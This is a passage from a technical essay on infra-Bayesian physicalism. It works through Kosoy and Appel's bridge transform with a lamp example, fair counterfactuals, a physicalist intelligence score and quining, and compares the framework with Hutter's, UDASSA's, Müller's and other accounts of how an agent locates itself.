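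Proposition 2.5 helps interpret the number. Suppose that with probability 0.6 the lamp displays the output, lit for 0 and unlit for 1, and that with probability 0.4 some process that ignores the program lights it three times out of four. The lamp is then lit with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if it is 1, as the hypothesis requires. No mechanism of this kind with a smaller chance of displaying the output can reproduce both figures, so the upper probability of 0.4 is the largest share of cases in which the lamp could behave as it does without the program.

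The 0.6 is only a lower bound. Br(Θ) also contains distributions with α = {y} everywhere, in which the program certainly runs, so the probability that it runs can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The 2021 transform never rules out that a program runs, but the 2025 version changes this.

### Why a single distribution fails

Suppose the agent is certain that the output is 1 and that the lamp has nothing to do with the program. The function that always gives 0 would move any mass on a triple with 0 in α to output 0, where Θ allows none. So α is always {1}, and the program counts as realized whatever the lamp does. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows the outputs of all programs, so by the same argument it would conclude that the universe runs every one of them.

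Spreading the probability does not help much, for the same reason as with the lamp in the previous section. Suppose Θ contains only one probability distribution and the contributions below it. Discarding α from any full distribution in Br(Θ) must then leave that distribution. If a full distribution in Br(Θ) put mass on a triple whose α contains a second universe y′, the function that sends everything to y′ would raise the mass on y′ above the limit set by Θ. So α is always {y}, and every program is realized.

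The argument covers every contribution except those with missing mass. With the probability of output 0 fixed at one half, the smaller of the two outputs' masses is 0.15 when the lamp is on and 0.05 when it is off. A contribution can put at most the sum of these, 0.2, on "unrealized", which is half the earlier figure, and it must lose 0.2 of its total mass to do so.

If a hypothesis assumes some fact about computations, the transform always treats that fact as manifest. This raises a doubt about whether manifest facts are objective, because a hypothesis seems to be just one agent's opinion. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe. Once it has learned the fact, its memory depends on that fact, so the fact is manifest in the physical world. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist would have to agree. They suggest looking for theorems under which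 physicalist agents must agree about what is manifest, but they have not proved any. The reply also covers only facts that an agent has learned, while the transform also treats a fact as manifest if a hypothesis assumes it and nobody has checked it.

### Checks on a calculation

Kosoy and Appel proved several properties that every bridge transform has. Anyone who computes a bridge transform can use these properties to catch mistakes, and they show how the transform behaves when the hypothesis changes.

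Discarding α from the result must give back Θ exactly, which is the most basic check on the transform. For example, in the distribution that reached the limit of 0.4, adding the two rows gives 0.9 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, the original figures for output 0. The function that leaves every universe unchanged guarantees that nothing outside Θ appears. Every member of Θ is recovered, because attaching α = {y} to it produces a member of Br(Θ). The transform therefore adds beliefs about which facts are manifest without changing the agent's beliefs about outputs and physics.

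A second check limits how large α can be. If y′ is in α in some triple with physical state x, then Θ must consider y′ and x possible together. If the lamp could also glow green, but only when the output was 0, a green lamp would force α to be {0}. The check doesn't restrict α for the original lamp, since either output can occur with either state of the lamp. The lower limit of 0.6 on the probability that the program runs comes entirely from the probabilities.

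Small changes in a hypothesis should also have small effects. If the lamp's probability under output 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the upper probability that the program is unrealized rises from 0.4 to 0.41. Kosoy and Appel proved this continuity for finite sets, but it fails when there are infinitely many physical states. For example, a pointer might stay at zero if the output is 0 and move by 1/n of a centimetre if it is 1. For every n, the two positions differ, so the program certainly runs. In the limit the positions coincide, and nothing shows that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel report that a weaker form of continuity still appears to hold.

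### Refining a hypothesis

An agent can refine a hypothesis by becoming less uncertain or by describing the world in more detail. In both cases the transform should be at least as informative as before.

For the first kind, if one belief is a subset of another, its transform is a subset of the other's transform. In the lamp example, the belief that fixes the probability of output 0 at one half is a subset of the original hypothesis, and its upper probability for "unrealized" is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the original.

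For the second kind, suppose a small screen beside the lamp shows the program's output. The upper probability of "unrealized" is 0 under a description that includes the screen and 0.4 under one that includes only the lamp. These are consistent because the detailed answer is one of those the coarse description leaves open. The same holds for a theory of atoms and a theory of tables and chairs that agree about the tables and chairs. Kosoy and Appel built the one-sidedness of the 2021 transform around this property. Any description might leave out some small feature of the world that depends on a program, so the agent can't conclude from a coarse description that the program does not run.

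A more detailed description does not always make more facts manifest. If the bulb is warm exactly when it is lit, adding its temperature to the description makes no difference. Kosoy and Appel proved this for any detail that depends on the outputs of programs only through the coarse state. The agent could fill in such detail from the coarse state without evaluating any more programs, so the detail adds no evidence about them.

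A related test is to replace the physical state with α and apply the transform again. α already contains everything the physical state reveals about computations, so the second application should add no information, and it adds none. For the lamp, this means discarding the lamp, keeping only a record of which outputs it left open, and transforming the belief about that record. The upper probability for "unrealized" is still 0.4.

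### Mixing hypotheses

Averaging behaves differently, as the previous section's example of the two opposed lamps shows. Under either hypothesis, the two distributions over the lamp have no state in common, so the upper probability for "unrealized" is 0.

In their equal-weight average over the same two lamp states, a lamp that is on half the time can go with either output. The contribution with output 0, α = {0, 1} and such a lamp belongs to the transform, because the result stays within the average whatever the function s does to the output. The upper probability for "unrealized" therefore rises from 0 to 1.

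Mixing can hide a dependence in this way, but it cannot create one. Kosoy and Appel proved that the average of the transforms is always a subset of the transform of the average. The two are equal when the hypotheses share no physical states, so putting the state spaces side by side, as in the previous section, loses nothing.

An agent should therefore transform its hypotheses first and mix them afterwards. For hypotheses Θᵢ with weights ζ(i), Kosoy and Appel define the transform of the whole prior as

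Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) pr Br(Θᵢ),

where pr discards the physical state and keeps the pair (y, α). With the two opposed lamps, this sum gives an upper probability of 0, as it should.

### Supposing facts and leaving out programs

An agent often needs to suppose that some fact about computations is true. It can do this before the transform, by keeping only the part of Θ in which the fact holds, or afterwards, by keeping only the triples in which y satisfies the fact and removing from α the universes that violate it. Both methods give the same result. For example, if the agent supposes that the lamp's program outputs 1, then either way α becomes {1}, the mass on a lit lamp is at most 0.3 and the mass on an unlit one is at most 0.7. Once the agent has supposed a fact, it can also drop the universes that violate it from Γ without changing the result.

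This last step lets the agent leave out programs whose outputs follow from those of others. If a second program always outputs the opposite of the first, the agent can ignore the second program, compute the transform for the lamp as before, and add the program back at the end. The set {0, 1} then becomes a set of two universes, one where the first program outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, and one where the outputs are swapped. Neither output is manifest, but the fact that they are opposite is, and the upper probability of 0.4 still applies.

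Programs that do not follow from others need more care. Take again the lamp that is lit exactly when the outputs of two programs differ, with total uncertainty about both, and suppose the agent wants to know about the first. It can treat the second program in three ways:

- It can ignore the second program. The lamp alone then reveals nothing about the first, and the upper probability for "unrealized" is 1.
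- It can treat the second program's output as part of the physical state. That output and the lamp together determine the first output, so the upper probability is 0.
- It can treat both programs as computations and, after the transform, keep only the members of α that have the second program's actual output. The upper probability is again 0.

Kosoy and Appel proved that the three methods always come in this order, from least to most informative, though two can tie, as they do here. The example also shows that the choice of programs to model can change the answer for a single program from "may well not run" to "certainly runs". Modelling more programs gives a more reliable answer, since ignoring a program discards evidence.

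### What justifies the definition

The second condition can naturally be read as saying that the outputs of programs can change freely as long as the facts that the physical world reveals stay the same. Kosoy and Appel mention this reading but say it did not lead them to the definition. They justify the definition mostly by the mathematical properties above. These properties do support it, because it would be hard to trust a transform that lost information when applied a second time or that changed the agent's beliefs about physics. But the properties do not show that this particular definition is the right one.

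*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post that applies the framework to quantum theory, says that allowing every function from Γ to Γ "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". A computational universe is normally an assignment of outputs to programs, and an arbitrary function ignores this structure. It might leave one universe unchanged and, in another that differs by a single output, change the outputs of a thousand unrelated programs. The post adds that its results on quantum theory mainly use the fact that, for any two universes, some function takes the first to the second. Those results might therefore survive, in some form, under a modified definition.

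The lamp shows that the choice of functions matters. Suppose the definition allowed only reversible functions, which never send two universes to the same one. For the lamp, this leaves two functions, the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps the outputs, and between them they still take each universe to the other. But the two constant functions that produced the limit of 0.4 are gone. The following distribution now passes both remaining tests:

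| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0, unrealized | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Output 1, unrealized | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Output 1, realized | 0 | 0.5 |

The upper probability for "unrealized" rises to 0.5, and the rule based on total variation distance fails. So the feature that the quantum results mainly rely on is too weak to support that rule.

A weaker restriction would allow only functions that change each program's output separately. It would keep the constant functions, and with a single program it would exclude nothing, so the lamp's 0.4 would not change. The limit on the size of α would still hold, since its proof uses only functions that the restriction allows. But the appendix's proof that an agent can drop universes from Γ once it has ruled them out uses a function that changes some universes and leaves the others unchanged. The restriction would generally exclude such a function,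 so this property would need a new proof or might fail.

A short list of natural requirements, with a proof that only one transform meets them, would settle the matter. Kosoy and Appel did not provide such a list and proof, and their own checks cannot serve as the list. A crude rival transform attaches α = {y} to every pair, so that every program always runs. Discarding α gives back Θ, and α is never too large. Applying the rival twice changes nothing. It respects refinement of both kinds, mixes without loss, and gives the same answer whether the agent supposes a fact before or after the transform. Of all the properties above, it fails only the total variation rule, since it gives an upper probability of 0 for "unrealized" even when the lamp ignores the program. That rule covers one program with two outputs and total uncertainty, and any list would have to extend it to the general case.

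One characterization does follow easily from the definition and a lemma in the appendix. Br(Θ) is the largest set of contributions that satisfies the first condition, gives only members of Θ when α is discarded, and is closed under every function s, meaning that applying s to a member and deleting the mass that leaves α produces another member. This determines the transform, but it relies on the same collection of functions that the quantum post calls into question.

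## Finding the agent and judging its policies

The bridge transform gives a belief about which programs the universe runs. To use this belief to make a decision, an agent also has to know which of those programs are itself and what would change if it behaved differently. A Cartesian model fixes both in advance by specifying an input channel and an output channel. IBP has no such channels and uses the agent's source code instead.

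Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent uses the transform to compare two counterfactuals about its own source code. In both, the input is "red room" and the output is which hand to lift, "left" in one and "right" in the other. If the physical world would differ between the two, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

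### The agent as a family of programs

The agent's source code G takes a history as input and outputs the next action. Since R includes the programs that compute G(h) for every history h, each computational universe y determines what the agent would do after every history. Gʸ(h) denotes the action that G outputs on h according to y.

In an example small enough to count by hand, the agent has two actions, a and b, and two observations, 0 and 1. It acts, observes, and acts again, so the horizon is 2.

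- A history is either empty or consists of one action and one observation. There are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 histories: the empty one, a0, a1, b0 and b1.
- A destiny consists of an action, an observation and another action, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 destinies.
- One program per history is enough, because an action takes one symbol to write. Five programs with two possible outputs give 2⁵ = 32 computational universes.

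Here R contains only the agent, so a computational universe is the same thing as a policy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions that toy examples often take this form. A horizon of 3 already gives 21 histories and about 2.1 million computational universes.

### Counting what one destiny reveals

Suppose that the physical state is a record of what the agent did and saw, that nothing else in the world depends on the agent's program, and that the record reads "a, 0, a". The agent did a at the start and did a again after seeing 0. These facts fix the output of G on the empty history and on a0. The outputs on a1, b0 and b1 could have been anything without changing the record, so α contains 2³ = 8 universes. Of the other 24, 16 would have started with b, and 8 would have started with a and then done b after seeing 0. (The 2021 transform also allows smaller sets α, in which more programs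 run. The counts here use the largest set.)

The next step is to decide which histories are the agent's own. Kosoy and Appel define a set H(y, α) of histories for whose next action the agent takes responsibility. A history h belongs to it when it meets two conditions:

1. For every action recorded in h, G takes that action at that point in every member of α.
2. Some destiny that begins with h is consistent with y under C, the relation that picks out the destinies in which the agent's computer returned only true results.

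The agent in the example has no computer, so the second condition excludes no histories. The empty history passes automatically because it records no actions. Both a0 and a1 record that the agent began with a, as it does in all 8 universes, so they pass too. The histories b0 and b1 fail because they record an opening move that G does not make, so the agent is responsible for 3 histories.

By a separate definition, the agent experiences taking an action after a history if the history is in H(y, α) and G takes that action in every member of α. This leaves 2 experienced actions, the opening a and the a that follows 0.

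| History | Output of G in the 8 members of α | Agent responsible? | Experienced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | a in all 8 | yes | a |
| a0 | a in all 8 | yes | a |
| a1 | a in 4, b in 4 | yes | none |
| b0 | a in 4, b in 4 | no | none |
| b1 | a in 4, b in 4 | no | none |

The history a1 is included even though the agent never saw a 1, because the first condition concerns only the actions already recorded in a history. It doesn't matter whether the universe ever runs G on that history. Including a1 does no harm, because nothing in this world depends on what G would do on a1.

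The second condition would matter if the agent had a computer. Suppose R also contains a program r, action a is the command to run r, and the next observation shows the result. If r outputs 0 in y, no consistent destiny begins with a1, and the agent is responsible only for the empty history and a0. If the computer malfunctions and displays 1 anyway, the agent does not count its next action as its own.

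The counts change when the universe runs the agent in other ways as well:

| What the universe runs | Members of α | Histories the agent is responsible for | Experienced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The destiny "a, 0, a" | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, and a copy that does a, sees 1 and does b | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The same destiny, and a copy started with the memory b0, which does a | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only a copy started with the memory a0, which does a | 16 | 1 | 0 |

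In the second row, two copies share a first step and then see different things. Both count, because IBP does not single out one observation as the "real" one. If somebody runs the agent from the start and feeds it a simulated 1, the agent really does see a 1. The copy in the third row does not count, because it wakes up remembering that it did b, which G would not have done. The copy in the last row has a memory that G might well have formed, but it does not count either, because the universe never ran G on the empty history and so no chain of steps leads up to the memory.

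Kosoy described this requirement to Filan as logical continuity, which physical interruptions don't break. For example, an agent that goes under general anaesthetic and wakes up with its sequence of actions and observations intact is still continuous.

Ten machines that run G on the same history count the same as one, because α determines only whether the universe runs G on that history. Kosoy defended this by asking where one copy becomes two. Two servers in separate rooms seem like two copies, and perhaps two servers side by side do as well, but it is hard to say whether a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays is one copy or two.

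### Naive and fair counterfactuals

To judge a policy π, the agent works out what it should believe if it follows π. It does this by keeping only the pairs (y, α) that are consistent with π. The difficult part is defining "consistent".

The naive definition requires Gʸ(h) = π(h) for every history h. In the 32-universe example, this means y must be π itself. Kosoy and Appel trace the idea to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and supposes that its program follows that policy everywhere.

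They rejected this definition because it holds the agent responsible for copies with false memories. In the third row of the last table, G does a on the history b0 in every member of α. A policy that starts with a and would do b on b0 is inconsistent with that world under the naive definition, although an agent following it never reaches b0. Kosoy and Appel call this unfair and argue that no guarantee about learning can hold under the naive definition, because an agent can learn only if it trusts its own memory.

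An invented example shows how the problem arises. Let the agent's loss be 0 if the universe runs a certain program that the agent values, and 1 otherwise. It has two hypotheses:

- In the laboratory hypothesis, with weight 0.4, the universe runs the agent from the start. If it does a, it sees 0, and the valued program then runs only if its second action is a.
- In the implant hypothesis, with weight 0.6, nobody runs the agent from the start. Somebody starts it with the memory a0 already in place, and the valued program runs only if it then does b.

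An agent that plans to begin with a must also choose an action for the history a0. Under the naive definition, doing a has a loss of 0.6, the whole weight of the implant hypothesis, and doing b has a loss of 0.4. The agent therefore plans to do b, which is wrong if its memory is genuine. More experience would not help, since an implanter can supply a memory of a thousand observations as easily as a memory of one. A hypothesis in which somebody starts the agent with every possible memory is short to state, and no observation counts against it.

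The fair definition requires Gʸ(h) = π(h) only for histories in H(y, α). In the implant hypothesis, α doesn't determine the opening move, so a0 isn't in this set, and the agent treats what the implanted copy does as outside its control. The worst-case loss under that hypothesis is then 1 whatever the policy. The total loss is 0.6 for doing a and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for doing b, so the agent does a. The implant hypothesis keeps its weight but adds 0.6 to both totals, so it no longer affects the choice.

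A drawback of fair counterfactuals is that an agent using them does not plan for its own behaviour after somebody tampers with its memory. It treats that behaviour as one more unknown part of the environment. If an intruder could rewrite a robot's log, the robot's designers might well want it to prepare for that. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions that formal guarantees and learning require.

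Kosoy and Appel called the fair definition tentative in 2021 because they had only one result in its favour. The result is that a policy's consistency with a pair (y, α) depends only on what the policy does after histories it could reach. In the example, the empty history is always in H(y, α), so a policy that starts with a is consistent only with universes in which G starts with a. Since y is a member of α, the histories b0 and b1 then fail the first condition, and the policy's instructions for them never matter. The 32 policies therefore fall into 8 groups of 4, and the policies within a group have the same counterfactual. The naive definition treats all 32 as different.

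This is a reasonable requirement, but many other definitions would presumably meet it too. Kosoy and Appel hoped that theorems about learning would show whether theirs is the right one.

### The expected loss of a policy

The expected loss of a policy combines the transform, the prior and the counterfactual. Let F(π) be the set of pairs (y, α) that are consistent with π under the fair definition, and let ⊤F(π) be total uncertainty over that set. Under the prior ζ, the loss of π is

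Lpol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤F(π))(L).

Here Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the transform of the whole prior, the weighted average from the previous section. The agent keeps only the contributions in Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) that put no mass outside F(π) and takes the worst-case expectation over them of L, a loss that depends on y and α. It prefers the policy for which this expectation is smallest. Because the masses in a contribution are never negative, a weighted average puts no mass outside F(π) only if none of the contributions in it does. The agent can therefore compute the loss under each hypothesis separately and add the weighted results, as in the implant example.

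The agent never updates the weights of its hypotheses, but evidence still affects what it does. Suppose that one hypothesis, with weight 0.2, predicts that a is followed by 0, and a second, with weight 0.8, predicts that a is followed by 1. Under the second hypothesis, the agent's output on a0 makes no difference to the world. As long as the agent's loss depends only on which computations the universe runs, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the loss of every choice after a0, so the best choice there depends only on the first. A Bayesian would reach the same decision by discarding the second hypothesis after seeing 0.

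An agent can ignore any hypothesis under which it does not exist, since its policy changes nothing there. Theories that explain how the agent came to exist therefore gain influence over its choices, an effect a Cartesian agent cannot take into account. Kosoy and Appel add that hypotheses with too many copies of the agent also lose influence. If the universe runs the agent on every history, some copy sees each outcome under any policy, so all policies have nearly the same loss. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a loss that depends on actions and not on observations, though they consider these contrived.

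The formula works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. Suppose the agent holds a single distribution, under which its first action is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1, and every outcome has a loss of 1. The counterfactual for a policy keeps only the mass on universes where G starts with the policy's first action, and missing mass counts as the best possible outcome, with zero loss. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 for a policy that starts with *b* and 0.9 for one that starts with *a*, so the agent would choose whatever it was least likely to do. Total uncertainty over G's outputs prevents this, because the belief then contains, for each first action, a distribution with all its mass on universes where G starts with that action, and the loss is 1 either way. The toy model in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also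 gives its agent total uncertainty about its own policy.

### Scoring a program

Lpol compares policies for a fixed source code, but a program has only one policy, the one it actually carries out. Kosoy and Appel therefore also define a score for programs, which they call physicalist intelligence. Let G* be the policy that G carries out, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. The score is

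g = −log Pr[Lpol(π, ζ) ≤ Lpol(G*, ζ)],

where π is a policy drawn at random from ξ. It measures how rarely a random policy does at least as well as the program. With logarithms to base 2, if 1 baseline policy in 32 does at least as well, g is 5 bits, and if 1 in a million does, g is about 20 bits. A program that every baseline policy matches or beats scores 0.

In the running example, suppose the agent always sees 0 after its first action, and its loss is 0 for the destiny "a, 0, a" and 1 for every other. Eight of the 32 policies produce that destiny. If the baseline gives all 32 the same probability, a program that follows one of the 8 scores log₂(32/8) = 2 bits. With this baseline, the score can't exceed 3 bits in any environment, because each policy has the same loss as the three others in its group. Under fair counterfactuals, good plans for situations that the agent could never be in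 don't raise the score.

The score depends on the prior ζ, the baseline ξ and the loss L, so the same program can score well under one loss and badly under another. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. The score also depends on the agent's source code G, because G determines which programs in the universe count as the agent. The loss may refer to G too, and must do so if the agent cares about its own experiences rather than someone else's.

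### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist counterpart to AIXI, the perfect agent of the Cartesian theory. Such a counterpart would be a program with infinite g. AIXI itself is not computable, so it has no source code to look for in the universe, and g is not defined for it.

"Infra-Bayesian physicalism" considers relaxing the definition to allow non-uniform agents, which can use a separately prepared program for each input size. This leads to a circular problem. The best policy depends on the agent's code, because the code determines where in the universe the agent is. If a designer finds the best policy for one code and writes new code to carry it out, the new code may have a different best policy. A perfect agent's code would carry out the policy that is best for that same code, and it isn't obvious that such code exists.

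An almost perfect agent is easier to find. A program that can read its own source code can search through policies and evaluate Lpol for each, using its own code as G. When it finds a policy whose loss is within some small margin ε of the lowest possible, it stops searching and follows that policy. The program never has to predict its own output, because it starts from total uncertainty about that output and tries one supposition after another. With 32 policies, the search means comparing 32 numbers (or 8, given the groups). For an infinite horizon, Kosoy and Appel expected such programs to reach any finite g, but they had not proved it in 2021 and listed it as an open task.

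### How a program gets its own code

The search relies on quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text. The program has two parts, a set of instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions. It cannot simply quote its whole text, because the quotation would have to contain itself. The instructions tell the computer to write out the quoted text twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks, which produces the complete program. The instructions can then do anything else with this text, such as search for it in a hypothesis about the universe. A general theorem guarantees that this is possible in every general-purpose programming language.

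The method does not lead to a unique program. Two programs with different text can both obtain their own code and search for the best policy, but each looks for itself and not for the other. In Kosoy's words, IBP "produces multi-valued prescriptions" when someone uses it as advice on how to act. She thinks this might help with some puzzles in which updateless agents do badly.

One of them is a three-player prisoner's dilemma by Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory. Two players run the same updateless program, and the third considers only the causal effects of its own choice. The game pairs them at random, and nobody knows whom they face. Suppose a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The third player defects. The two identical programs know that they choose alike, so each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5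 × 0 = 1.5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. They therefore cooperate, and the third player gets 5.

Kosoy raises the possibility that the updateless players lose because of which code they have, rather than because of their decision theory. If a third player followed the same theory with a different quine, its choice would not be tied to theirs, so it could defect and also get 5. This would make the puzzle less troubling for the theory, but it leaves open which quine an agent should choose to be.

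Humans raise a different difficulty because they don't know their own source code and can't get it by quining. Kosoy's answer depends on what the theory is used for. Someone who wants advice from it should follow a procedure that gets its own code by quining, in effect running an IBP agent in their head with their own prior and values. If the aim is to describe how intelligent someone is, only whoever calculates g needs to know that person's code. Kosoy and Appel had listed uncertainty about one's own source code as a topic for future work, but later noted that quining might make it unnecessary.

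The answer about description seems sound. The answer about advice is a problem for anyone with selfish values. The procedure finds copies of itself, but a person who cares about their own future experiences cares about copies of themselves. The loss function would have to refer to the person's code, which the person doesn't have.

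## Comparing the answer with other ways for an agent to locate itself

An IBP agent finds itself by looking for its own code, so its hypotheses need no pointer to a particular camera or brain. Most rival proposals do need one, though their supporters reply that it adds little complexity. Whether that is right depends on what the pointer has to do and how much harm a mistake would do.

### An address in the universe

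A Solomonoff learner needs no special machinery to locate itself. It favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. If the data come from a camera in a universe with simple laws, the best program probably simulates the universe and then reads off the camera's output. The learner finds the rule for reading off the output, called the bridge rule, in the same way that it finds the simulation.

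Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, defines a complete theory as a pair of programs, where q generates the universe and s extracts one observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

Without s in the sum, absurd theories would score best. For example, a few lines of code can write the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string. That string contains every finite string, including a complete digital record of our universe. But nobody can use it for prediction without knowing where in the string they are, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

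In a universe with ordinary physics, the address is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among 7 billion, making 111 in total. He guesses that a simple program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 characters, and that the shortest might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, in which case the address would add less than 1 per cent to its length.

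Kosoy and Appel, by contrast, think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws. The two estimates measure different things. Hutter's 111 bits index sorted lists of stars, planets and people, but a program that starts from quantum fields must first recognise them. He also suggests giving coordinates, which would avoid the sorting, but the program would still have to turn the fields at that place into pixel values or nerve signals. Hutter's definition of s includes this translation, but his estimate leaves it out, and Kosoy and Appel give no figure for it either.

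Even 111 bits matter for some of the five complaints, because they give an otherwise equal hypothesis without those bits an advantage of 2¹¹¹, or about 2.6 × 10³³, to one. A hostile simulator such as Mu can gain most of that advantage by writing Kappa's observations where a very short program can read them. The towel problem also remains, because s can contain the exception as an instruction to output something different after the first all-black frame. Hutter's criterion does better than AIXI on origins. If the universe that q generates never produces the observer, s has nothing to read and must contain the observations itself, so a theory whose history leads to the observer has an advantage.

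UDASSA applies the same idea to single moments of experience. Each observer-moment (the complete content of one experience) gets a weight from all the programs that output it, and shorter programs count for more. The name combines the universal distribution, Solomonoff's weighting by program length, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". UDASSA came out of mailing-list discussions among Wei Dai, Hal Finney and others, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later wrote it up.

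A typical program of this kind again consists of a universe and an address. Two copies have two addresses and so about twice the weight. UDASSA can therefore give a numerical answer to the puzzle of the two servers side by side, but it has to accept that an experience counts for more on bulkier hardware, because pointing into a computer that fills twice the volume takes about one bit less. IBP rejects the extra weight for copies and for size, since in IBP the universe either runs a program on a history or does not. UDASSA does no better than Hutter's criterion against the towel or the hostile simulator.

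### Starting with the observer

Müller (2018), in *Mind before matter*, does not start with a universe at all. Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, represents everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment as a finite string of bits. He postulates that after the states x₁, …, xₙ, the chance that the next state is y is

P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁, …, xₙ, y) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

Here the P of a sequence is roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Solomonoff used this quantity for prediction, but in Müller's theory it determines what will happen.

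Müller then derives an external world. If a computable random process with a description of L bits generates sequences of observer states, then with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, the chances for the observer's next state converge to those of the process. The process can be a simulated universe with a "locator function" that picks out the observer, in which case L includes the bits needed to locate the observer.

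He also proves that if every state so far has passed some computable test, the chance that the next one fails tends to zero as the states accumulate. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that arise from random fluctuations with false memories of an ordinary life. Under the theory, an observer whose states have long been typical of life on a planet will very probably go on having such states, however many Boltzmann brains a cosmological model predicts. IBP instead handles false memories with the fair counterfactuals described in the previous section.

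In the towel example, a Solomonoff learner that gives a weight of 1/33,000 to a change in physics after a blackout is merely too uncertain, but under Müller's postulate it seems that the observer's world would really change with about that probability, because nothing else determines the next state. The theorem about tests does not help, since the first black frame is the first failure of the test "some pixel is lit". The postulate also gives every state a successor, and Müller accepts a form of "subjective immortality" in extreme cases. The theory has no actions or values, so it does not address the complaint about values.

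### Universal agents that include themselves

In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012), the environment runs the agent. The agent's current program is a string of bits that the environment can overwrite, so modifying or destroying the agent is an ordinary event. A designer chooses the program that leads to the highest expected utility among all programs up to a certain length.

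*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) applies the idea to people by treating the program at each moment as an encoding of a person's brain. It also simplifies the utility function to depend only on the current program, not on the whole sequence of programs. But the agent's prior is still over such sequences, and a physical theory can predict them only with a bridge rule for finding the agent's bits in the world. This approach therefore helps with the agent's ending but does not shorten the bridge rule.

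Nate Soares's report for MIRI, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), separates two tasks: inferring from sensory data a universe that contains and computes the agent, and achieving goals in that universe. Soares describes the obstacles to formalising each task and leaves both open, while IBP attempts both.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes the most developed successor to AIXI. AIXI predicts what it will perceive if it takes a given action. The new agent also predicts its own actions, so it is uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings. Its hypotheses, called universes, are probability distributions over histories of actions and perceptions. They include every computable distribution, and simpler ones get more weight.

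An agent that weighs all computable universes is not computable, so a universe that contains it may not be among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by building on reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that use the same device. Their agents can then predict one another consistently. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

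They also prove that a simplicity prior always links an agent's policy to its environment, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. An IBP agent looks for its own program, and the hypothesis has to supply any link to a similar program with different code.

These universes still describe what passes through one agent's interface. They can include physics only as part of a program that outputs that agent's perceptions, so the problems of the bridge rule, the towel and the hostile simulator all remain. Unlike Orseau and Ring, Meulemans and colleagues leave out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

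### Whether a bounded cost matters

The best defence of the older view is that it does need a bridge rule, but the rule worsens predictions too little to matter. If the true hypothesis takes K bits, Solomonoff's mixture gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. Loss here is surprise measured in bits, so an event to which the learner gave probability 2⁻ᵏ adds k bits. The learner therefore loses at most K bits more in total than somebody who knew the truth from the start, however long it runs. A bridge rule of 8,000 bits adds at most a kilobyte to that loss, which is about a ten-millionth of the data that a camera sending a million bits a second produces in a day.

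Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a stronger version of this defence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They measure simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", which is all the information a learner can already access. For an AI program on a computer, this includes storage, network connections and its own code. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about the data. If so, a physicalist predictor could do better only by a limited amount, and only if it had such information in advance.

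Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard. They grant that the choice of description language is a major problem, since any prior can count as a preference for short descriptions in some language. They respond by replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility. IBP faces the same problem, because it also needs a simplicity prior and has no agreed one yet.

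The first part of Kosoy and Appel's reply is that the bound covers prediction but not action. In the password example, a few extra bits made the search far longer. But a physicalist agent at the same keypad needs just as many tries, so the example counts against Cartesian agents only where part of the bridge rule works like a password, as with a motor that responds to one command in a million. The rule for reading a camera doesn't work like a password, because every frame provides feedback on it.

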